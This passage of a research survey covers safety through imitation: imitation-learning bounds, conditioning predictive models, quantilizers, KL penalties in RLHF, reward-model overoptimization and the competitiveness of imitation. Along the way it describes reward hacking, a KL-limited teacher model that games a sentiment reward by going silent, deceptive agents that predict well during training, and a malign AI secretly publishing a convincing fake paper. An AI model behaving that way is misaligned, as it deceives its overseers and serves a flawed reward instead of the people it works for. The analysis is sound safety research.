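| Imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

If hypothesis 1 is true, the human never deletes such an email, and neither does the imitator. More generally, as long as the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, the imitator never takes an action that the human would never take. The probability that the true hypothesis always stays among the leading ones is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight.

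This resembles KWIK learning, in which the learner also requests the answer when its hypotheses disagree. But the simplest KWIK learners discard a hypothesis after one wrong prediction, which doesn't work if the human acts partly at random.

The imitator asks less and less often. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most

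|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

The sum is finite, so the probability of asking the human must shrink towards zero, although the human may have to stay available forever. The bound is also extremely large. Because α must be smaller than w, the initial weight of the truth, the bound grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w. Halving w therefore makes the bound at least 16 times as large.

In practice the imitator may need far less help than the formula suggests. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million hypotheses about how she chooses. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked her about 487 times on average, or for roughly one client request in 25, and no client quit. The formula gives about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this example if all hypotheses start with equal weight.

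A separate theorem bounds the probability that the imitator causes a harmful event that the human would cause only rarely. The bound approaches zero as the human's probability does, but very slowly. With the travel agent's values, it is below 100% only if the human's probability is less than one in 10 to the power of 10¹⁶. The theorem therefore gives no useful assurance about a mistake that a careful person makes once in a million times.

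The analysis assumes that the true description of the human is among the hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic in many settings. If this assumption is false, the leading hypotheses may all predict the same action, one the human would never take, and the imitator will then take it without querying the human. Cohen and colleagues suspect that a close approximation of the true description would be enough, but they have not proved it.

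### From one trusted person to many writers

Language-model pretraining is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, but the "expert" is everyone whose writing is in the training data. Even a model that imitated perfectly would only continue a text as its likely author would, and nobody has checked whether that author is trustworthy.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, compare the process that collects the training data to a camera pointed at the world. A prompt describes what the camera has just recorded, and the model predicts what the camera will record next. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from ARC, it produced text presented as a full solution. The new title changed the kind of document the model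 was predicting, but the result was not necessarily the model's best attempt at a solution.

To imitate one trusted person, developers would have to identify that person in the prompt or train the model further on the person's own answers. A model that has too little information about someone will fill the gaps with what is typical of other people. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model told that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area might predict that he went home to his family. If it were also told that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might instead predict that there had been an earthquake.

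### Does predicting people take more than human ability?

Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting human text remains hard even for a system as intelligent as the people who wrote it. A web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author could start with the primes and multiply them, but a model predicting the page sees the product before the factors, so it has to factor the product. Similarly, a scientist reports the result of an experiment after seeing it, while a model has to predict the result.

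The same holds for mistakes. People make them without effort, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of that person. An actress who plays someone's errors perfectly is not as error-prone as that person. Yudkowsky concluded that it would be surprising if models trained on this task thought like humans.

Prediction also differs from fooling a discriminator. If a person makes up a nonsense word, an imitator can fool the discriminator with any equally plausible word, but under the logarithmic loss, a model does better the more probability it gives to the exact word the person chose.

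Several readers objected that the difficulty of a training task does not show what the trained model is like. Chess and calculating digits of π also reward superhuman ability, and a system with limited resources may stop improving far below the best possible score. Yudkowsky replied by endorsing a narrower reading, that prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. One reader added that developers now also use synthetic data and human feedback, so the limits of pure text prediction matter less. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related objection that people, described at the same level, are predictors too, because they predict what their senses will register next.

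Even the narrower claim is a problem for human imitation. A model may have to do some planning itself to predict how someone would carry out a long project. If it is better at planning than at working out what the person wants, it could predict well in training and later produce a competent plan for the wrong goal. An imitator no more capable than the person would at least be less able to carry out such a plan than a more capable model.

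### Predicting the wrong author

An accurate predictor can also be dangerous if the author it predicts is not human. Hubinger and colleagues consider it highly unsafe to ask a powerful model to predict another AI system, or itself, because that system may not be safe. Developers already build chatbots by having a model predict what an AI assistant would say. Asking for a research paper from 2050 carries the same risk, because an AI with harmful aims might have written it.

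Asking for a paper from the present doesn't remove the danger if the paper is implausibly good. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model assigns a one in a million chance to humans solving AI alignment this year and a one in 100,000 chance to a malign AI secretly publishing a convincing fake. If the prompt presents a convincing solution, those estimates make a malign AI ten times as likely as a human to be the author.

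Hubinger and colleagues therefore propose having models predict humans working on hard problems in a world without powerful AI. Labelling the training texts with their dates and web addresses would let developers specify a source more precisely. To rule out jokes and fiction, developers could add news reports about the paper and signed endorsements from researchers to the prompt. They could also remove training data that make the intended scenario look implausible.

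However, these measures only describe observations. Developers can write in a prompt that researchers endorsed a paper, but this does not ensure that a human wrote it, and an AI able to fool those researchers could have obtained the same endorsements. A solution to ELK would give developers access to what the model believes about the facts. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to find out what people could do safely without one.

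The proposal also requires the model to be a pure predictor rather than, for example, a deceptive agent that predicts well during training. Hubinger had earlier distinguished these two issues as *outer alignment* (whether the objective is good) and *inner alignment* (whether training produces a model that pursues it). In 2023 he and his co-authors thought pretraining was relatively unlikely to produce deceptive agents, because prediction is such a simple objective. They hoped that tools for inspecting models would address the remaining risk.

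The theorems on cloning offer little help here, because they apply to prompts from the same source as the training data. A request for research far better than anything people have written does not come from that source, and a model can score nearly perfectly in training no matter how it would respond to such a request.

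## Staying close to human behaviour: quantilizers and the KL penalty

Even a perfect imitator does a task only about as well as the people it copies. A system that maximizes a reward can do better, but it also exploits any error in the reward. A compromise is to start from a *base policy*, such as human demonstrations or a model pretrained on human text, and use a reward to improve on it by a limited amount. Taylor's 2015 quantilizer does this, and chatbot developers do something similar with the KL penalty.

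### Choosing at random from the best actions

A *quantilizer* ranks the actions its base policy might take by expected utility, its estimate of how well each one serves its goal. It then picks at random from the best fraction q. If the base policy takes action a with probability p(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability

P(a) = p(a)/q if a is in the best fraction, and 0 otherwise.

(An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left.) So no action is more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy.

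MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Suppose the most profitable plan would crash the market, and human traders would choose it one time in a million. A maximizer will certainly carry it out. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 will do so at most one time in 10,000.

The same reasoning covers every kind of harm at once. Let c(a) be the harm done by action a that the utility function leaves out, with c(a) never below zero. Since P(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action,

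Σ P(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)·c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base policy, whatever c is. To guarantee this for every possible c, a system must keep P(a) ≤ p(a)/q for each action, because all the harm might come from that one action. Within this limit, the system is most useful if it gives the best actions as much probability as allowed, which is what a quantilizer does. *When to use quantilization* notes that imitation is the special case q = 1. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer turns into a maximizer.

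*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The apple picked is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected it. Searching the heap for the most extreme apple might turn up the rotten one.

Quantilizing also avoids a problem with *satisficing*, where a system accepts any plan that is good enough. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that must have a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paper clips. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and it would accept that plan because it meets the target. A satisficer might also build a maximizer to do the job. A quantilizer is unlikely to do either if its base policy hardly ever would.

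### Where the quantilizer's guarantee runs out

Taylor and colleagues thought the main problem was finding a suitable base policy. It has to be safe to sample at random, yet good enough that a random action from its best 1% solves the task. If people would find a cure for a disease in only one attempt in a billion, q has to be about one in a billion, and the guarantee then allows a billion times the base policy's harm.

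The guarantee also weakens when a quantilizer makes many decisions. Suppose it makes 20 trades and uses q = 0.5 for each. Every trade is at most twice as likely as before, but a particular sequence of 20 trades can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. If the harm comes from the combination of trades, expected harm can grow by the same factor. Quantilizing whole sequences avoids this but gives up much of the performance gain. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the harms from separate decisions are independent.

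MIRI's summary mentions another weakness, which appears when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects. Suppose a typical human plan does 100 units of unmeasured harm and 101 units of unmeasured good (invented figures), so people can act this way without making things worse overall. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do up to 10,000 units of harm, and nothing ensures that it also does more good.

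### The KL penalty

Chatbot developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a language model learns to earn high scores from a reward model. To keep the trained policy π near the base policy π₀, they subtract a penalty based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

This is the logarithm of how much likelier each reply y has become, averaged over the replies the new policy gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If every reply the policy gives has become 100 times likelier, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Training then maximizes

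E[r(y)] − β · D(π‖π₀),

where r is the reward and β sets the price of moving away from the base policy. The best policy for this objective is

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taylor's proposal to reward variety in informed oversight led to the same formula.

For example, suppose the base policy gives reply A 90% of the time and reply B 10%, and B earns one point more. B's probability rises to 23% with β = 1 and to 94% with β = 0.2. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a reply the base policy would never give keeps a probability of zero.

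In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayesian updating, where the base policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence supplied by the reward, and the trained policy is the posterior. They also describe a simpler kind of update, which removes unacceptable texts and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. A quantilizer does this by removing everything outside the best fraction.

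### An average limit and a limit on every action

Both methods rely on a base policy to make strange actions unlikely. But the quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become, while a limit on KL divergence applies only to the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and base probabilities. A policy can therefore make a few actions far more likely if it leaves the rest nearly unchanged.

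To compare the two, take a disaster with a probability of one in a million under the base policy. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of at most 4.6 nats, because no action is more than 100 times as likely as before. Now take any policy with the same limit of 4.6 nats. If it gives the disaster probability x and scales everything else down evenly, its divergence is

x · ln(x/0.000001) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − x)/0.999999).

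This reaches 4.6 nats at x ≈ 0.38, so the policy can make the disaster about 380,000 times as likely without exceeding its budget. To keep the probability below one in 10,000, the budget would have to be under 0.0004 nats, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

A *chi-squared* penalty averages the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) minus 1, instead of the ratio's logarithm, so it penalizes large ratios much more heavily. The quantilizer's chi-squared divergence is at most 99.

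| Limit on the policy | Highest possible probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times as likely (quantilizer, q = 0.01) | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | About 1% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | About 38% |

These are worst cases. A policy trained with the KL penalty reaches 38% only if the reward favours the disaster, which by the formula for the best policy means scoring it about 13.3 × β points above everything else. If the reward stays between 0 and 1, no reply becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely. With β = 0.2 that is a factor of 148, nearly as strict as the quantilizer. So the penalty can give the same kind of guarantee if the reward has a narrow range, β is fixed and training finds the best policy. But developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, and then only the limit on the average remains.

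### What happens as optimization increases

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much one can optimize against an imperfect reward model before it becomes unreliable. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with it and used them to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized replies for the proxy's score and scored the results with the gold model.

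One way to optimize is *best-of-n*, which samples n replies from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This makes no reply more than n times as likely as it was under the policy, so best-of-100 has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 nats for n = 100. A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* suggests approximating a quantilizer in a similar way, by sampling from a language model before it has had any reinforcement learning.

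As the proxy's score rose, the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimization*. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score for best-of-n followed

R = d · (a − b·d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = a/(2b), and by the time the divergence is four times as large, the formula predicts that the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the term b·d became b·log d. The cap on each reply therefore didn't stop quality from falling. A quantilizer's guarantee limits harm relative to the base policy, but it doesn't ensure that more optimization produces better work.

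Adding a KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it widened the gap between apparent and real quality. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding could depend heavily on their settings, but they set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve in methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

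Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how large the divergence should be for a given amount of data. In their model, where reply quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain over the base policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, ln(1 + 2pM) is about 13.3 nats. Ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 nats and raise the limit on the gain by about 8%. Aouad and colleagues also ran experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and their formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results.

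A KL limit of 13.3 nats chosen to get the best average quality is poor at preventing disasters, because a policy within that limit can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 97%.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the KL penalty can fail completely for some kinds of error. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a reply and X is the error. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. When the heavy tail comes from the error, such a policy may be no more useful than the base policy.

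For example, suppose that the base policy gives a reply with an error above t with probability 1/t². A new policy raises this probability to 10/t, which adds at least 10 points to the average reward. With t = 1,000, the new policy gives such a reply 1% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.08 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 replies, and the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats, so the penalty is negligible even though the average reward still rises by at least 10 points.

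If the errors instead have light tails and are independent of the true value, reducing the penalty makes the true value grow without limit, provided it has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore looked at the scores of two open reward models. On text from a chatbot, the scores of the larger one, Starling 7B, were close to a normal distribution, which has light tails. They also searched for strings with extreme scores and found little to exploit. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and gained less than 0.03 points.

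These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't establish this. Kwa and colleagues also think errors in real reward models are probably not independent of true value. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

Heavy tails would be a problem for a quantilizer too. Kwa and colleagues also studied a system that picks at random among replies whose reward is above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, a very high threshold selects replies with large errors and average true value. The quantilizer would then do no better than its base policy, although its expected harm would still be at most 1/q times the base policy's.

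### When the base policy is itself an imitation

In practice, the base policy is a model that has learned to predict people, rather than the trusted human behaviour it has stood for so far. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that staying close to such a model doesn't keep a system close to the people. Suppose the people would never take some action, but the model, because of its uncertainty, gives it a probability of one in 1,000. A policy that takes the action equally often can have zero KL divergence from the model even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

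The danger is greatest in situations that never occurred in the training data. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how the people behave, with more weight on simpler ones. One of these hypotheses is the true one with an added clause: "but once event E has happened, do whatever earns the most reward." If E has never happened, the data can't rule this hypothesis out, so the imitator has to give it some weight. If the clause takes 20 bits to write down, that weight is about a millionth of the true hypothesis's weight.

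A system that maximizes reward can wait for E and then act on the clause. This adds at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, to the KL divergence in total, however long the behaviour continues. More training data hardly helps, because the system only has to wait for an event that has not happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows extremely slowly. Quantilizing whole courses of behaviour with q = 0.01 would limit the probability of this behaviour to about one in 10,000, but the people being imitated would never behave this way.

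Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral, a language model. The system played a teacher and earned reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, or 0.5. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. A budget of 10 nats should roughly exclude behaviour rarer than one in 22,000, but Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep giving empty answers to a student who says "I didn't want to bother you."

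Most of the KL divergence came at the start, when the teacher switched to silence, and staying silent added almost none. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, silence was at least as common. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per word. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

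This is bad teaching rather than a catastrophe, and the theorem concerns an idealized imitator that no one can build. The experiment also leaves part of the argument untested, because the theorem depends on reward-maximizing behaviour in general having a short description, and silence is an example that is simple to describe.

### Other ways to keep a system close

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator from "Fully General Online Imitation Learning" as the base policy. This imitator asks the human for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. If the true hypothesis is among these, the imitator is no more likely than the human to take any given action, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the human. But nobody yet knows a practical way to build this imitator for a large model.

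Cohen and colleagues show that measuring distance from the base policy by *total variation*, which adds up the differences in probability, is worse than using KL divergence. Under a total variation limit, only the actions that maximize the reward become more likely, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing the situations two policies reach rather than the actions they take. One slight turn of the wheel at a bend can put a driver off the road, even if thousands of other actions match a careful driver's. However, Kwa and colleagues find that their result on heavy tails also applies to KL penalties that compare situations.

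### Whether training recipes still use the penalty

Many newer models learn to reason by training on problems whose answers a program can check. A common method is GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its standard form includes a KL penalty, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes one in its account of how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1.

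*DAPO* (2025), an open training system, removed the KL penalty. Its developers reasoned that a model has to move far from where it started to learn to write long chains of reasoning, so restricting that distance serves no purpose. They also replaced the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, because reward models are prone to reward hacking. *UloRL* (2025) followed DAPO in removing the penalty, and *DeepTool* (2026) also set it to zero.

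*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the clearest reason for dropping the KL penalty. A learned reward model is trained only on data from the reference policy, so the new policy should stay near those data, but an answer checker doesn't have this limitation. Without the penalty, developers also don't have to keep a second model in memory. *Learning When to Think* (2026) adds that the penalty discourages a model from trying new reasoning strategies.

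Other recipes keep the penalty in some form. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) includes a corrected version among several measures to stabilize training, but reports that a weak penalty or none can work better in areas such as mathematics. *Think Twice* (2025) also keeps it for stability. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty got worse during training when rewards were sparse. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, uses the penalty to prevent over-optimization, which is closer to its original purpose.

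Several of these recipes no longer measure distance from a model of human behaviour. *Target Policy Optimization* penalizes distance from a recent version of the policy. *ARMOR* (2026) uses the best model found so far as the reference, and reports that even this does not keep training stable, because the penalty doesn't stop a model from abandoning good ways of reasoning. When the reference moves during training, the policy can end up far from where it began, even if the penalty keeps each step small.

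A newer reason to keep a small KL penalty is to preserve variety. In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training without the penalty collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. But *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the usual penalty lowers the share of correct answers when the reference model is imperfect, and proposes a version that avoids this loss.

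Published recipes therefore suggest that the penalty plays a smaller role in training on checkable answers, though this may not hold for unpublished methods. Checking answers removes only some reward errors, because a program can pass its tests without doing what people wanted.

### Safety or stability?

Kwa and colleagues describe the main purpose of the KL penalty in RLHF as limiting the damage from errors in the reward model. This is a safety purpose in a broad sense, and quantilizers serve the same one. But Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the motivation for the penalty was not widely understood, and they explained it in terms of fluency and variety. Without a penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text, which is undesirable even if the reward is perfect.

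Developers probably adopted the penalty mainly because it produced better text from an imperfect reward model. Their later choices fit this explanation. When answer checkers made the reward more reliable, many dropped the penalty, while others kept it to stabilize training or updated the reference model as the policy changed. A developer who relied on the penalty to stop rare disasters from becoming more likely would have had a reason to keep the original reference model, even if performance suffered somewhat.

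Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers limits on optimization as a safety measure and cites the 2016 paper for the idea. It predicts that these limits would restrict a system's planning so much that they would not be worth the loss in performance.

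## The competitiveness objection to imitation-based designs

The main attraction of imitation is that people are a fairly safe thing to copy. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction, and explain why they think all six go wrong. People who raise the competitiveness objection can accept this. Their argument has four steps:

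1. An imitator cannot do much better than the people it copies.
2. Copying a person may be harder than training a system to do that person's job directly.
3. Developers will therefore choose designs that go beyond imitation.
4. The danger comes from those other systems, and a safe imitator does not prevent it.

Hubinger separates two meanings of competitiveness. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the system without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system could do the work that people want advanced AI for. With imitation, it also helps to separate the computing power required from the human data required. An imitator that needs 100 attempts to match a stronger system's single attempt loses no performance, but each answer takes 100 times as much computing power.

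### How firm the ceiling is

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give a short proof that an exact imitator cannot beat its best teacher. Suppose k experts supply equal shares of the training data, and R(fᵢ) is the average score of expert i. With unlimited data, the trained model f chooses each action as often as the experts do on average, so

R(f) = (1/k) · Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ).

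This holds only if the model picks actions at random in the experts' proportions. Developers can instead lower the *temperature*, which shifts probability towards the most likely action. Suppose three chess players each find the best move in some position 60% of the time and otherwise blunder in different ways. An exact imitator also finds it 60% of the time, but one that always plays the most likely move finds it every time, because it effectively takes a vote among the players.

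Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models on records of online chess games, limiting each model to players below a certain rating. At almost zero temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about a 1500 level. In the weaker model's games, the share of moves that a strong chess program ranked best rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that level. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games varied too little. A 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does. Voting removes only the mistakes that people don't share, and Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence that it produces solutions beyond those of human experts. If a design imitates one trusted person, lowering the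 temperature removes that person's occasional lapses but not their consistent errors.

Another way past the ceiling is to run many copies for a long time. A thousand copies working around the clock at ten times human speed would do about 27 person-years of thinking per day. But people who work on a problem for five years learn from it, while an imitator whose training has ended can only keep notes. If developers let it keep learning from its own results, it is no longer a pure imitator, and the argument that imitation is safe may no longer apply.

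Amplification organizes the copies into a team and trains the next model to imitate the team. Hubinger thinks this approach could do whatever people want from advanced AI as long as people can always break a hard task into easier ones. It would fall short if some tasks need insights that people can't reach by dividing up the work. He expects the training to be practical for tasks that consist of reasoning, but not for fine motor control. To be practical, the model also has to compress the team's work into a much smaller computation, and it could then become more capable than the overseer that checks it.

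### What training on outcomes adds

Today's leading models start by imitating human text and then learn from outcomes through reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning only makes a model succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes do, a pure imitator has the same abilities but needs more attempts. The limit on what imitators can do matters much more if reinforcement learning creates new abilities.

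Researchers usually measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has about a 72% chance of solving it within 128. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while a high k also counts problems that it can solve only occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain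 this, because when Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

Training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did raise its score at every number of attempts (k). So in these experiments, unlike reinforcement learning, imitation added ability, but it required a stronger model to imitate. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes gains at both 1 and 256 attempts from combining reinforcement learning with a teacher's guidance on the hardest problems. Some of that gain may also come from the teacher.

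Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reached a different conclusion. They trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at various points during training. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to about 18% with one attempt, and also raised its accuracy with 32 attempts. These figures exclude some early runs that failed to improve. When they first trained the model to imitate worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised accuracy with one attempt but lowered it with 32. They conclude that the imitation stage causes the narrowing.

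This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw the same narrowing in mathematics models that had no such stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, while some of the original models in Yue and colleagues' study needed hundreds of attempts to overtake the versions trained with reinforcement learning.

#### New methods and new combinations

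Experiments with artificial tasks give researchers more control over what a model already knows. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way at random. They then applied reinforcement learning on longer puzzles. Models that knew only one method levelled off at 50–60% accuracy, while models that knew both learned which puzzles suited which method and reached at least 95%. The researchers saw no model invent a method it lacked. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematics problems that call for an unfamiliar strategy, where accuracy after reinforcement learning stayed near zero in most settings.

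There is better evidence that models can learn to combine skills they already have. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve larger puzzles than those they had trained on, including some whose solutions had a new structure. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems gave a model with 4 billion parameters 69.4% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. But that figure is an average over eight attempts, so it doesn't show whether the original model would have solved the same chains with enough tries.

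In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the answer depends on what the model can do beforehand. Qu's task is to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, then add three to the new first digit. For example, 52731 becomes 27315 and then 57315. Qu taught several small models each operation separately until they made almost no mistakes, showed some of the models examples that combined the two, and then gave all of them the same reinforcement learning.

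| Model | Combined examples seen | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |

Without combined examples, the Qwen model never succeeded, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reward. Reinforcement learning raised both measures when successes were rare, but mainly made successes more reliable when they were already common. Gemma only appears to be an exception. Qu found that before reinforcement learning it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems within 64 attempts each. If it solved each of these 6 only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts.

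For most purposes, Gemma lacked the ability before reinforcement learning, because a developer who relied on the imitator alone would have to run thousands of attempts per problem. One could still say that reinforcement learning only selected something Gemma could already do, so the dispute is partly about how rare a success can be before it stops counting as an ability. These experiments used small models, and larger ones may start with more successes to build on.

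Repeated attempts preserve some of the safety of imitation. Returning a correct answer from k attempts is a form of best-of-n sampling, which limits how much more likely any answer can become. This limit may be useful at k = 128 but is very weak at k = 21,000. The method also needs a program that can recognize a correct answer.

Games show how large a gap a pure imitator might have to close. Yue and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning in games such as Go has produced new strategies and better-than-human play. They suggest that language models may not have done the same because the space of possible texts is too vast to explore, or because the models get too little experience of acting in an environment over many turns. If developers overcome these limits, an imitator that matches one human expert could fall far behind models trained with reinforcement learning.

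### Copying the engineer or designing the engine

In 2016, Taylor and colleagues raised a different worry, that imitation might not scale to tasks such as designing a new type of jet engine. A system that imitates an engineer may have to learn a detailed psychological model of that engineer, which might be much harder than learning to design engines. It would have to predict habits, wording and mistakes that have no effect on the engine.

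The history of language models counts partly against this objection. Pretraining on the writing of many people was a practical first step towards mathematics and programming, and Qu's experiment suggests why, since a system that never succeeds cannot learn from rewards. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei describes the same sequence, with imitation first getting a model to the point where it sometimes succeeds. After that, developers generally prefer to train it on its own attempts, because its strengths differ from those of people. So imitation can be more efficient than direct training at the start but less useful later. But Taylor and colleagues asked about faithfully imitating a particular person at a difficult task, which is much more demanding than learning from a mass of text.

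If developers can't achieve faithful imitation, they need a substitute. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considered having the system maximize a rater's score for how closely its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He called this a sensible response and the only one that was really understood at the time. But such a system can gain from the rater's mistakes, which is a problem that imitation was supposed to avoid.

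Imitation can also require a lot of human data. Bansal and colleagues used a dataset with about 23 worked solutions per problem. When they trained a model to imitate just one solution per problem, it did worse on single attempts than a model trained by reinforcement learning, which needed only the final answers. A model trained to imitate all the solutions did better than the reinforcement learning model when each had 8 or 32 attempts per problem. Imitation can compete when demonstrations are plentiful, but Bansal and colleagues think this is rarely realistic. It is even less realistic if every demonstration has to come from the same trusted engineer.

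### What developers will choose

Imitation was once more common than it seemed. *How common is imitation?*, an essay on the Arbital website, points out that systems for translation, transcription and object recognition all copy human workers. According to the essay, the difficulty with scaling up these techniques is that they may stop working, and developers would then replace or augment them.

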